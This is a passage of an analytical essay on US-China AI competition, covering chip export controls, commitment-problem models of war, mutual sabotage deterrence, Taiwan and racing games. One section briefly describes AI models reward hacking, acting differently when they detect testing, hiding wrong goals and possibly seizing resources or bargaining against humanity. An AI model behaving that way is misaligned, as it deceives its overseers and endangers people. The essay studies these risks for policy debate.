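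Amodei has long denied that these positions conflict. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he said that he still worried about a race, especially one between two equally matched countries. His reasoning is similar to Aschenbrenner's. A leader can slow down only if it has time to spare, and chip controls are meant to provide that time. But Amodei also thinks a global slowdown requires China's cooperation, so he is asking Beijing to cooperate with a plan that would keep it behind.

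### Is China racing for superintelligence?

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. China's more recent plans give little support to the idea of a race to superintelligence. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national strategy. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to boost the economy and deal with the effects of an ageing and shrinking population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general artificial intelligence only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial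 intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind.

Stated plans are weak evidence on their own, since a government that wanted to dominate the world would be unlikely to announce it. China's use of its computing power is better evidence. A serious state programme to build AGI with American companies' methods would probably need to concentrate a large share of the country's best chips. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do this. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

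Chinese developers' goals are more ambitious than their government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. But their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will lead to it and thinks that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, describes Chinese companies as racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

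Even so, China's models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. A country that set out to spread AI through its factories could later switch to racing for superintelligence, and its chips, power stations and engineers would be useful for both.

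China may be holding back because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on larger and larger models would make little sense for companies with few advanced chips and limited capital. American export controls are one reason for the chip shortage, and they make it harder to tell what China wants, because a government that would race if it could may behave much like one with no interest in racing. Public evidence suggests that China is mainly pursuing wide use of AI, but nobody can be confident that it would still do so with unlimited chips.

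### America's aims by the same test

Judged by public statements alone, the United States looks more like the state that wants dominance. Its government has published a plan to achieve global dominance, its president says that the winner takes all, and a congressional commission has asked for a crash programme to acquire AGI. China's published plans contain nothing so explicit. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its first line made life very difficult for people in China trying to argue for safety measures.

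American behaviour is less consistent. The government has not created the commission's programme, and private companies have done most of the building. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) describes how the government annoyed many national security experts in 2025 by allowing Nvidia to resume selling H20 chips to China. The government later agreed to sales of the more capable H200. A state determined to keep its rival from superintelligence would be unlikely to allow either sale. But the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, which could produce a decisive lead even if the government did not plan one.

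Some of the talk of a race is probably meant for other Americans. Schaub distinguishes between explaining a state's actions abroad as attempts to influence foreigners and explaining them as attempts to win support at home. American companies have good domestic reasons to talk about China. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a proposed Californian safety law would let China take the lead. Companies now also use the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to stop selling China advanced chips, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling them.

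Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that race rhetoric might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that people linked to the United States made up and spread almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues compare this story with past cases in which groups with special access to information, and something to gain, exaggerated a foreign threat.

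A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essay appeared, but he may still have believed what he wrote. There is a stronger reason to doubt that China is racing for superintelligence: the people who say it is have produced little evidence from China itself. Beijing risks a similar mistake about the United States. If its analysts take an American lobbying slogan for a statement of strategy, they will think the country is more united and determined than it is.

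### Chip controls: protection or containment?

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy to a general concern about the misuse of AI, which narrowed to a concern that China, as an authoritarian state, might reach AGI first. Officials then helped American developers while trying to slow Chinese ones. They chose to restrict chips because a government can control them more easily than ideas or code.

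Supporters call the controls defensive. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told the Senate on behalf of Anthropic in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly (Chhabra 2025). At Davos the next month, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Its argument still follows from the deterrence model, because chips are the kind of concession that makes a rival stronger for the next confrontation.

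Beijing regards the controls as containment. The US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American rules, then softened this to a warning about risks. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry complained that Washington was interfering in how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). "Tripping others won't make you run faster," its spokesperson said. After Amodei's essay in September 2026, the same state-run newspaper called his proposals a Cold War playbook. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political and ideological security.

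Both descriptions of the controls can be accurate. A state protects its lead by keeping its rival behind, and the rival loses the same chips whatever the motive. The controls would look more defensive if Washington said how large a lead it needed, or what China could do to have them lifted. Without either statement, China's leaders have reason to expect the controls to stay whatever China does.

China's anger is weak evidence of its motives, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would both object. Its behavior once it can buy chips again is better evidence. At the end of July 2025, after the United States had agreed to resume H20 sales, China summoned Nvidia over an alleged security problem with its chips, which the company denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) expected the government to then limit official purchases and push harder for domestic chips. A government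 that thought the race would be over in two years should have bought every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about not depending on America, which fits both a state that fears being cut off again and a patient rival that expects a long contest.

The controls may also create the danger that they are supposed to prevent. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tighter American restrictions corner China and lead it to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan, where manufacturers make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Sacks feared that the controls would give China a reason to build its own chips, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American ones. The case for the controls depends as much on when superintelligence arrives as on what China wants. If it is close, a delay of a few years could be worth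 all of these risks, but if it is many years away, China will probably have its own chips by then.

### What would tell the two apart

The best evidence of a state's motive would be an action that a state seeking security would readily take and one seeking dominance would refuse to take, or the reverse. If China gathered its best chips and researchers into one secret programme, leaving less for the factories and hospitals that its plans now favour, that would be a strong sign of a bid for superintelligence, because it would be hard to explain commercially and a government would not do it just to make an impression. But it would not show whether China wanted to rule others or feared being ruled.

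Washington could learn more about China's aims by offering to relax its chip controls if China let inspectors check that its largest data centres were not being used to build superintelligence. Under the deal, the United States would accept the same checks. A Chinese government that wanted AI mainly for its economy would give up little by agreeing, though it might refuse for fear of spying. The offer would also test American aims, because if American leaders rejected equal limits even with good inspection, it would be hard to argue that they wanted only security.

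Even a clear answer about a government's aims would soon be out of date. Presidents and party leaders change, and a government that is content with equality today may become more ambitious once its AI is far better than anyone else's. Americans who think that only a lead can keep them safe could therefore believe everything the Chinese government says about its present aims and still refuse to let China get ahead.

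## The view that superintelligence creates a commitment problem

China could have reason to attack an American project to build superintelligence even if the United States wanted only security and China's leaders knew it. Once the United States could impose its will on everyone, nothing would force it to keep promises it had made while it was weaker. On this view, the danger comes from how much power superintelligence would move from one state to another, and how quickly. Knowing a rival's present aims would not remove the danger, since those aims may change.

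### When a shift in power is too fast

Powell worked out when a coming shift in power makes war unavoidable even though both sides know everything about each other. In his model, two states share something that produces benefits every year. Either can start a war, which settles who gets the benefits from then on but destroys some of them. If one state is about to become stronger, it has to persuade the other not to attack first. It can offer all of this year's benefits, but for later years it can credibly promise only what it will still be willing to give once it is stronger. If the declining state values this offer less than fighting now, it attacks.

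Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year and each state values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so holding it forever is worth 10. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning the prize forever and suffers total losses of 0.5 from the war. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to it.

If its chance of winning falls to 0.1 next year, a war then would be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its rival need not offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, which is all of this year's prize plus the discounted value of its later position, so it does much better by fighting now. If its chance falls only to 0.45, a later war would be worth 4 and peace up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, slightly more than war now, so peace holds. Peace fails if its chance falls below about 0.44.

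The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. If the declining state's chance of winning drops by five percentage points a year, it still falls to 0.1 after eight years, but in each of those years its rival can offer enough to keep the peace. In the first year, the rival must offer 0.9 of the prize.

The prospect of a very destructive war also helps keep the peace. If war would do 4.5 of damage to the declining state, as a nuclear war might, fighting now is worth only 0.5 to it. If it waits, it can still have this year's prize, which is worth 1. It therefore stays at peace, even though its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year, when it would be too weak to fight and might get nothing. This assumes that complete submission is worth 0. Leaders who expected a dominant rival to overthrow or kill them might value it far lower, and some might then prefer even a nuclear war.

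These figures also assume that the rising state sets the terms after the shift. Powell's general condition is kinder to peace, because it lets the declining state receive everything that the rising state could not win by force. Let M<sub>R</sub> and M<sub>D</sub> be what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting today, M<sub>R</sub>′ what the rising state could secure next year, δ the weight on next year, and B the value of the whole prize. War follows when

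δM<sub>R</sub>′ − M<sub>R</sub> > B − (M<sub>R</sub> + M<sub>D</sub>).

The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each state has received as much as it could get by fighting. If war costs the rising state 0.5 as well, the surplus in the example is 10 − 4.5 − 4.5 = 1, and the fall in the declining state's chance of winning to 0.1 produces a shift of 0.9 × 8.5 − 4.5 = 3.15. War still follows, but with these costs it requires that chance to fall below about 0.34.

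Powell describes another reason to fight, which doesn't require a sudden shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival forever but find the expense of doing so worse than fighting one war. Powell thinks President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the burden of staying ready to retaliate instantly against the Soviet Union. An AI race that neither country could safely leave might eventually impose a similar burden.

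Ordinary economic growth rarely moves power fast enough to meet Powell's condition. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". The argument about AI therefore depends on superintelligence being an exception, which many people dispute.

### China's choice

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads, though the roles could be reversed. The first claim is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. The second is that China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months. The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

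China's fear would depend on how far its AI was behind America's, since being a week behind might not matter. But a small lead could grow quickly if AI took over AI research. And if the Americans lost control of their system, China would be no safer than if they had kept it. Still, nuclear weapons may protect China even from a much more capable rival. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a whole nuclear arsenal would probably leave some warheads working, potentially dozens.

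If the change is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and if it is too fast, China may not notice until it can no longer respond. Delaney thinks that a change lasting months to years would probably give China enough time to act. In Powell's model, states know exactly when the shift is coming, but real governments would have to recognise it as it happened.

The commitment problem affects China's decision whether to attack. A government that breaks a promise normally risks sanctions and the loss of allies, but these would matter little to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney allows that the United States might leave China alone anyway, because a confrontation could interrupt trade and very rapid economic growth, and any surviving Chinese missiles could still destroy American cities. But China's leaders would have to rely on the Americans continuing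 to find these reasons persuasive long after China had lost the means to influence them.

Delaney puts the chance of the first claim at about 70%, and the chance of each of the others, if the earlier ones hold, at about 60%. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. The same estimates imply a more alarming result, about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them matter. The 25% figure would be 51% if each claim had an 80% chance, and under 13% if each had a 50% chance.

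Russia might have more reason to attack than China, because it has little hope of catching up in AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using this danger to keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

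On this view, a rival that builds superintelligence may control it and use it to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so those states will not wait to find out which one occurs.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, that rivals also have the means to act. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that understands this should expect rivals to wreck its project before it is finished. It then has less reason to try, and more reason to accept limits and inspections that apply to both sides.

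The attacks would escalate in stages. Governments would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects. If they found something alarming, they could secretly interfere with the training of a model, then launch open cyberattacks, and then physically damage data centres or power supplies. After that, they could widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to stop and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough.

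The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could always retaliate. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first part of the arrangement.

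Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD and say the comparison was only meant to help explain the idea. They argue that MAIM needs no retaliation and works even if the victim can't tell who sabotaged it, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their reply answers the charge that they misunderstood MAD, but it gives up the main reason to expect stability. Under MAD, a country whose missiles were safe on submarines could wait when it received a frightening report, whereas under MAIM, waiting could mean losing the last chance to act.

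They also call this sabotage preemption, though strictly it is preventive. They would probably answer that seeking total dominance is already an act of war. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes the bid for dominance. Their answer is reasonable if dominance is the aim, but a rival sees only data centres and models, which a company may be building to make money.

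### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which a very large number of AI systems design the next generation without people doing the work. They say that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that this is enough time to intervene.

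In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this line comes too late. He points out that models used for ordinary programming are also useful for AI research, so the step from acceptable work to forbidden work is short. Developers can't reliably predict how good a new model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to judge this from a distance. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of many chips in one place, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

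Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could agree on earlier lines if drawing the line at automated research proves too late, and that a line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. A state can also use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

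American policy on Taiwan, which MIRI uses as an example of deterrence, suggests a limit to this answer. Washington is deliberately vague about whether it would fight for the island, but a full-scale invasion would be easy to recognize. With AI, the event meant to trigger the response is unclear. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether it had happened, and the one that thought it hadn't would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

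Inspections would help, and the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to rely on espionage at first and add inspections later. That would avoid the circularity if spies could learn enough, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) casts doubt on whether they can.

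Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) took this worry further in an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr recalls that they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think agreed warnings and a gradual series of responses would reduce the danger.

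Whether they are right depends on what states would do without such a doctrine. If governments were going to attack each other's projects anyway, some rules would help. But Mazarr finds that most reports on official Chinese views give no sign that Beijing sees a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If the doctrine led Beijing to look for such a moment, it could make an attack more likely.

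### Could sabotage stop a project?

Mazarr and his colleagues doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that if someone interferes with training, developers can restart it from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but this only slowed them down, though he admits that the sample is small.

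Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. It forces the rival to spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research. A rival that continues despite repeated warnings also reveals how determined it is. Slowing both sides could also make bargaining easier, because slow shifts in power are less dangerous than fast ones.

However, unreliable sabotage is a poor substitute for war. In the example where war costs 0.5 and the declining state's chance is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, suppose that sabotage costs nothing and, if it works, keeps the chance at 0.5 permanently. Even if the declining state also received all of this year's prize, it would prefer sabotage to war only if sabotage worked at least 85% of the time. It would do better to try sabotage first and fight if that failed, provided it learned of the failure soon enough. So the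 case for escalating gradually also depends on how long the shift in power takes.

An attacker must consider how its target might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a response, much as the declining state keeps the peace when war costs 4.5. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to use sabotage as they understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but greater willingness to use sabotage would not make retaliation any less destructive.

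Even a believable threat may fail to deter. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, the winner's advantage is so great that each country would rush to deploy unsafe systems before the other. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race at all costs if it expected strong resistance. They have a good point about the costs, because a state that stops early avoids the risk of a wider war and may get its rival to stop as well.

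If China can steal an American model, it may also not need to destroy it. Wildeford and Delaney treat theft as a reason to doubt that one country would ever get far ahead. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their article that theft is arguably itself a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Successful theft would give China less reason to go to war, though Delaney warns that China might have too few chips to compete even if it had the same models.

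The critics would rather make AI projects difficult to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a more resilient AI industry, and Mazarr would disperse and protect data centres so that a first strike achieved little. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see such protection as a drastic escalation. Both sides may be right, because protection could discourage attacks once it was complete, but while it was being built a rival would see its chance to stop the project disappearing and might attack.

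### Taiwan

Whoever controlled Taiwan's chip factories could gain power to use in later disputes. Taiwan is therefore like the islands that Stalin wanted from Finland, or like the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria that Powell gives as an example from the 1967 war.

Powell reports Fearon's surprising result that two states bargaining over strategic territory never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. One state makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept, and the other gradually loses its position. War becomes a danger when a single concession causes a jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war would destroy 20% of the benefits at stake, the concession must raise the receiving state's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to create this danger. If war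 would destroy half of the benefits, the concession must raise that chance from 0% to 100%.

Chip sales are easy to divide into small concessions. Washington can let China buy a few more chips or slightly better ones, and can later tighten the limits. Control of Taiwan's chip factories, by contrast, could change hands all at once, and the transfer would be very hard to reverse.

A war over Taiwan might leave China little to control, however. Fighting could wreck the island's chip factories, which also depend on foreign machines, materials and skilled engineers. China might then gain few chips, but it could still gain on the United States if production stopped, because American developers depend heavily on Taiwanese chips while export controls already deny China many of the best ones. The fewer chips China gets from the factories, the less it loses if they close. This is one argument for selling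 it some advanced chips, though doing so would also help it catch up.

Building chip factories in America would eventually make Taiwan less important to the AI race. Until the factories opened, however, Chinese leaders who wanted to slow American AI could conclude that moving against Taiwan would be more effective now than later. American leaders would also have more reason to fight for the island while they still needed its chips, which should make China more cautious. Which effect would be stronger depends partly on whether the two governments expect superintelligence before or after the factories open.

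China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the competition over AI, and a war could begin there for reasons unrelated to chips. Delaney thinks attacks on AI facilities in the United States would then seem less outlandish, because the two countries would already be fighting.

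## The view that a shared danger makes restraint rational

The theories of war described so far assume that states control their weapons. In Powell's model, for example, the state that grows stronger can use its strength as it likes, and its rival worries only about what it will demand. Advanced AI may be different, because a state could win the race to build it and then lose control of it, which would harm both states. On this view, a large enough danger gives each state a selfish reason to hold back, so they can avoid a race without liking each other.

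Nuclear weapons once raised a similar worry. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, recall that people discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The test went ahead safely, and nuclear weapons still need people to fire them. A superintelligent system, however, could act by itself, and much of its military value would depend on that ability.

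### How the winner could lose control

Developers train AI largely by rewarding the behaviour they want, but capable models often earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues add that training shapes a model's behaviour without revealing the reasons for it. A model with the wrong goal may therefore behave well until its circumstances change. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes adjust their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring. A superintelligence could do great harm without being hostile. More power and resources help with almost any goal, so it might take what people need because it was useful.

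Nobody knows how likely this is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 survey of AI experts, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Typical forecasts of extinction itself are closer to 5%. These are guesses about systems that do not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review's conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

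If AI systems had their own goals and enough power to resist, they might become a party to the bargaining. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Goldstein, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. People would find it hard to measure the AIs' strength, and rapid improvement would make a bargain hard to trust, since the AIs might soon be able to demand better terms. The two sides might also lack the common reference points that help human enemies limit a war. For example, human armies can agree to spare each other's cities, which AIs may not have. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics. He leaves out AIs far stronger than people, because they could win so easily that they would have little reason to bargain.

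### A race with a shared danger

A simple game shows how this danger affects two rival states. Suppose A and B are both trying to build AGI. The first to succeed gets 10 and the other gets 2, because some of the benefits spread. Each state can either race or take care, which is slower. If both race or both take care, they have equal chances of winning and each expects to get 6. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and the careful state expects 3.6.

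If the winner built its system in haste, both states also lose *k* on average. This number combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, so a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each state 60 makes *k* equal to 6. A system built with care is safe. The expected payoffs are:

| | B takes care | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 6 for each | A: 3.6 − 0.8*k*; B: 8.4 − 0.8*k* |
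| **A races** | A: 8.4 − 0.8*k*; B: 3.6 − 0.8*k* | 6 − *k* for each |

When only one state races, the expected loss is 0.8*k*, because there is a 20% chance that the careful state finishes first.

If B takes care, A gains 2.4 by racing but adds 0.8*k* to its expected losses, so A does better by racing only when *k* is below 3. If B races, A gives up 2.4 by taking care and avoids only 0.2*k* of expected losses, so A does better by taking care only when *k* is above 12.

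When *k* is below 3, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both take care. When *k* is between 3 and 12, the game is a trust dilemma. When *k* is above 12, taking care is best even against a rival that races.

In the trust dilemma, a state should take care if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (12 − *k*)/3*k*. It has to be more than two-thirds sure when *k* is 4, more than one-third sure when *k* is 6, and more than one-ninth sure when *k* is 9. The catastrophe here falls on both states, and a worse one makes trust easier, whereas in Jervis's version of the game a catastrophe for the state that held back alone made trust much harder.

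Many governments probably fear both kinds of catastrophe. Suppose coming second would mean conquest, so the loser got −30 instead of 2. The game would then remain a prisoner's dilemma until *k* reached 15, and holding back alone would make sense only when *k* was above 60. If the loser instead got 6, the two thresholds would fall to 1.5 and 6. Two governments could therefore agree about the danger of losing control and still disagree about whether to race, because one feared its rival more.

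### The racers' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks the race is worth winning should also think it is very dangerous. The case for an American race assumes that superintelligence will give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it.

They think it also makes the disaster more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to catch up or stop the leader, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress. Fast progress leaves little time to develop ways to control AI, and methods that work on one system may fail on a far more capable one. Racing makes this worse by drawing people and computing power away from research on control. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the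 system could end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

This argument is a good reply to people who want to race because they expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough. It is weaker against those who want a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman describe that as the dominant view in American politics and do not regard it as a race to superintelligence. The argument also does not show how likely a loss of control is, and they take no position on that question. Aschenbrenner, for example, accepts that superintelligence would be decisive but thinks a careful leader could control it.

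Their own example shows why a government might accept the danger. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not, and they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction. On those figures they should build it. But the answer changes if an agreement brings the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, or if the leaders think extinction is more than twice as bad as Chinese domination.

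Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They use illustrative payoffs, which they did not estimate, of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (Their printed table fits this only if the second state's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. A lone racer would get much more than 2 if AI turned out to be easy to control.

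### What the published models add

Formal work on the subject began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and they are tempted to give up the most when the race is close. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon say that this model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' decisions to invest, and add them. The 2016 model also assumes that the harm from a disaster cannot exceed the benefit of winning, and Roussel and colleagues remove that limit.

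The model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND is similar to the game above. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk, and exactly one of them gets AGI. The main difference is that if either country speeds up, both bear the full loss from the danger, even if the careful one finishes first. With the payoffs used here, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if that loss were below 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and a trust dilemma if it were higher.

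Holding back alone would never be the best choice, however great the harm, because a careful country could not avoid a danger that its rival had already created. Which assumption is better depends on what happens after someone wins. If the first system ends the race, a careful winner removes the danger. If the loser goes on to finish its own hasty system, as Roussel and colleagues accept is possible, a country gains much less safety by holding back alone.

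Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, each country earns something from ordinary AI. A country that races alone might earn less, because its rushed products might fail or put off customers. Suppose the cost of the danger is only 1, so that racing is worthwhile in the single-round game. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, two countries that are taking care will keep doing so as long as racing alone would earn at least 0.16 less per round before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, racing alone would have to earn at least 1.4 less. Countries that expect AGI to be far away should therefore find it easier to hold back.

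Countries can also threaten that if a rival speeds up, they will punish it by racing in every later round. The threat works only if they can detect the rival's decision and expect enough rounds to punish it. AGI ends the game, so a country that gets it first may never face the punishment.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and a pausing state has none. By their formulas, if two equally capable states think coming second is worth nothing, and effort largely decides who wins, both race when the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the gain from a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Between these figures, they face a trust dilemma. If coming second is worth 30% as much as winning, the figures fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall when the outcome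 is more uncertain, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

The two states respond differently if one is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both raced or both paused. The leader should pause, even if its rival races, once a disaster would be about as bad as winning is good. The follower should race against a paused leader until a disaster would be about 3.7 times that bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. This supports Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's argument that a lead makes it possible to be careful, but it also suggests that the follower could take advantage of that care.

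The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists widely agree that developers can build it safely. The paper's model fits such a prohibition poorly. In the model, one state still gets superintelligence safely if both pause, whereas a real ban would make both go without it, at least for a time.

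Suppose that in the earlier game a ban gave each state a payoff of 1, and that a state that broke it alone would be certain to get AGI first. Both states would prefer the ban to a race if *k* was above 5. But a state that expected its rival to comply would still break the ban unless *k* was above 9. The danger must therefore be greater to make a ban stable than to make both states build carefully.

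These models give each state only two choices. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the two end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible only when Root also includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

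Repeated play worsens the competition in Root's model but can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so its effect depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds. A government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI has a reason to hold back, but also a reason to sabotage the rival's project, even if it completely trusts the rival's intentions.

### When a greater danger does not deter

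Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. He considers two states that are both close to deploying AGI. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the winner, π the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each state, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets nothing from AGI, the first state to deploy expects

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

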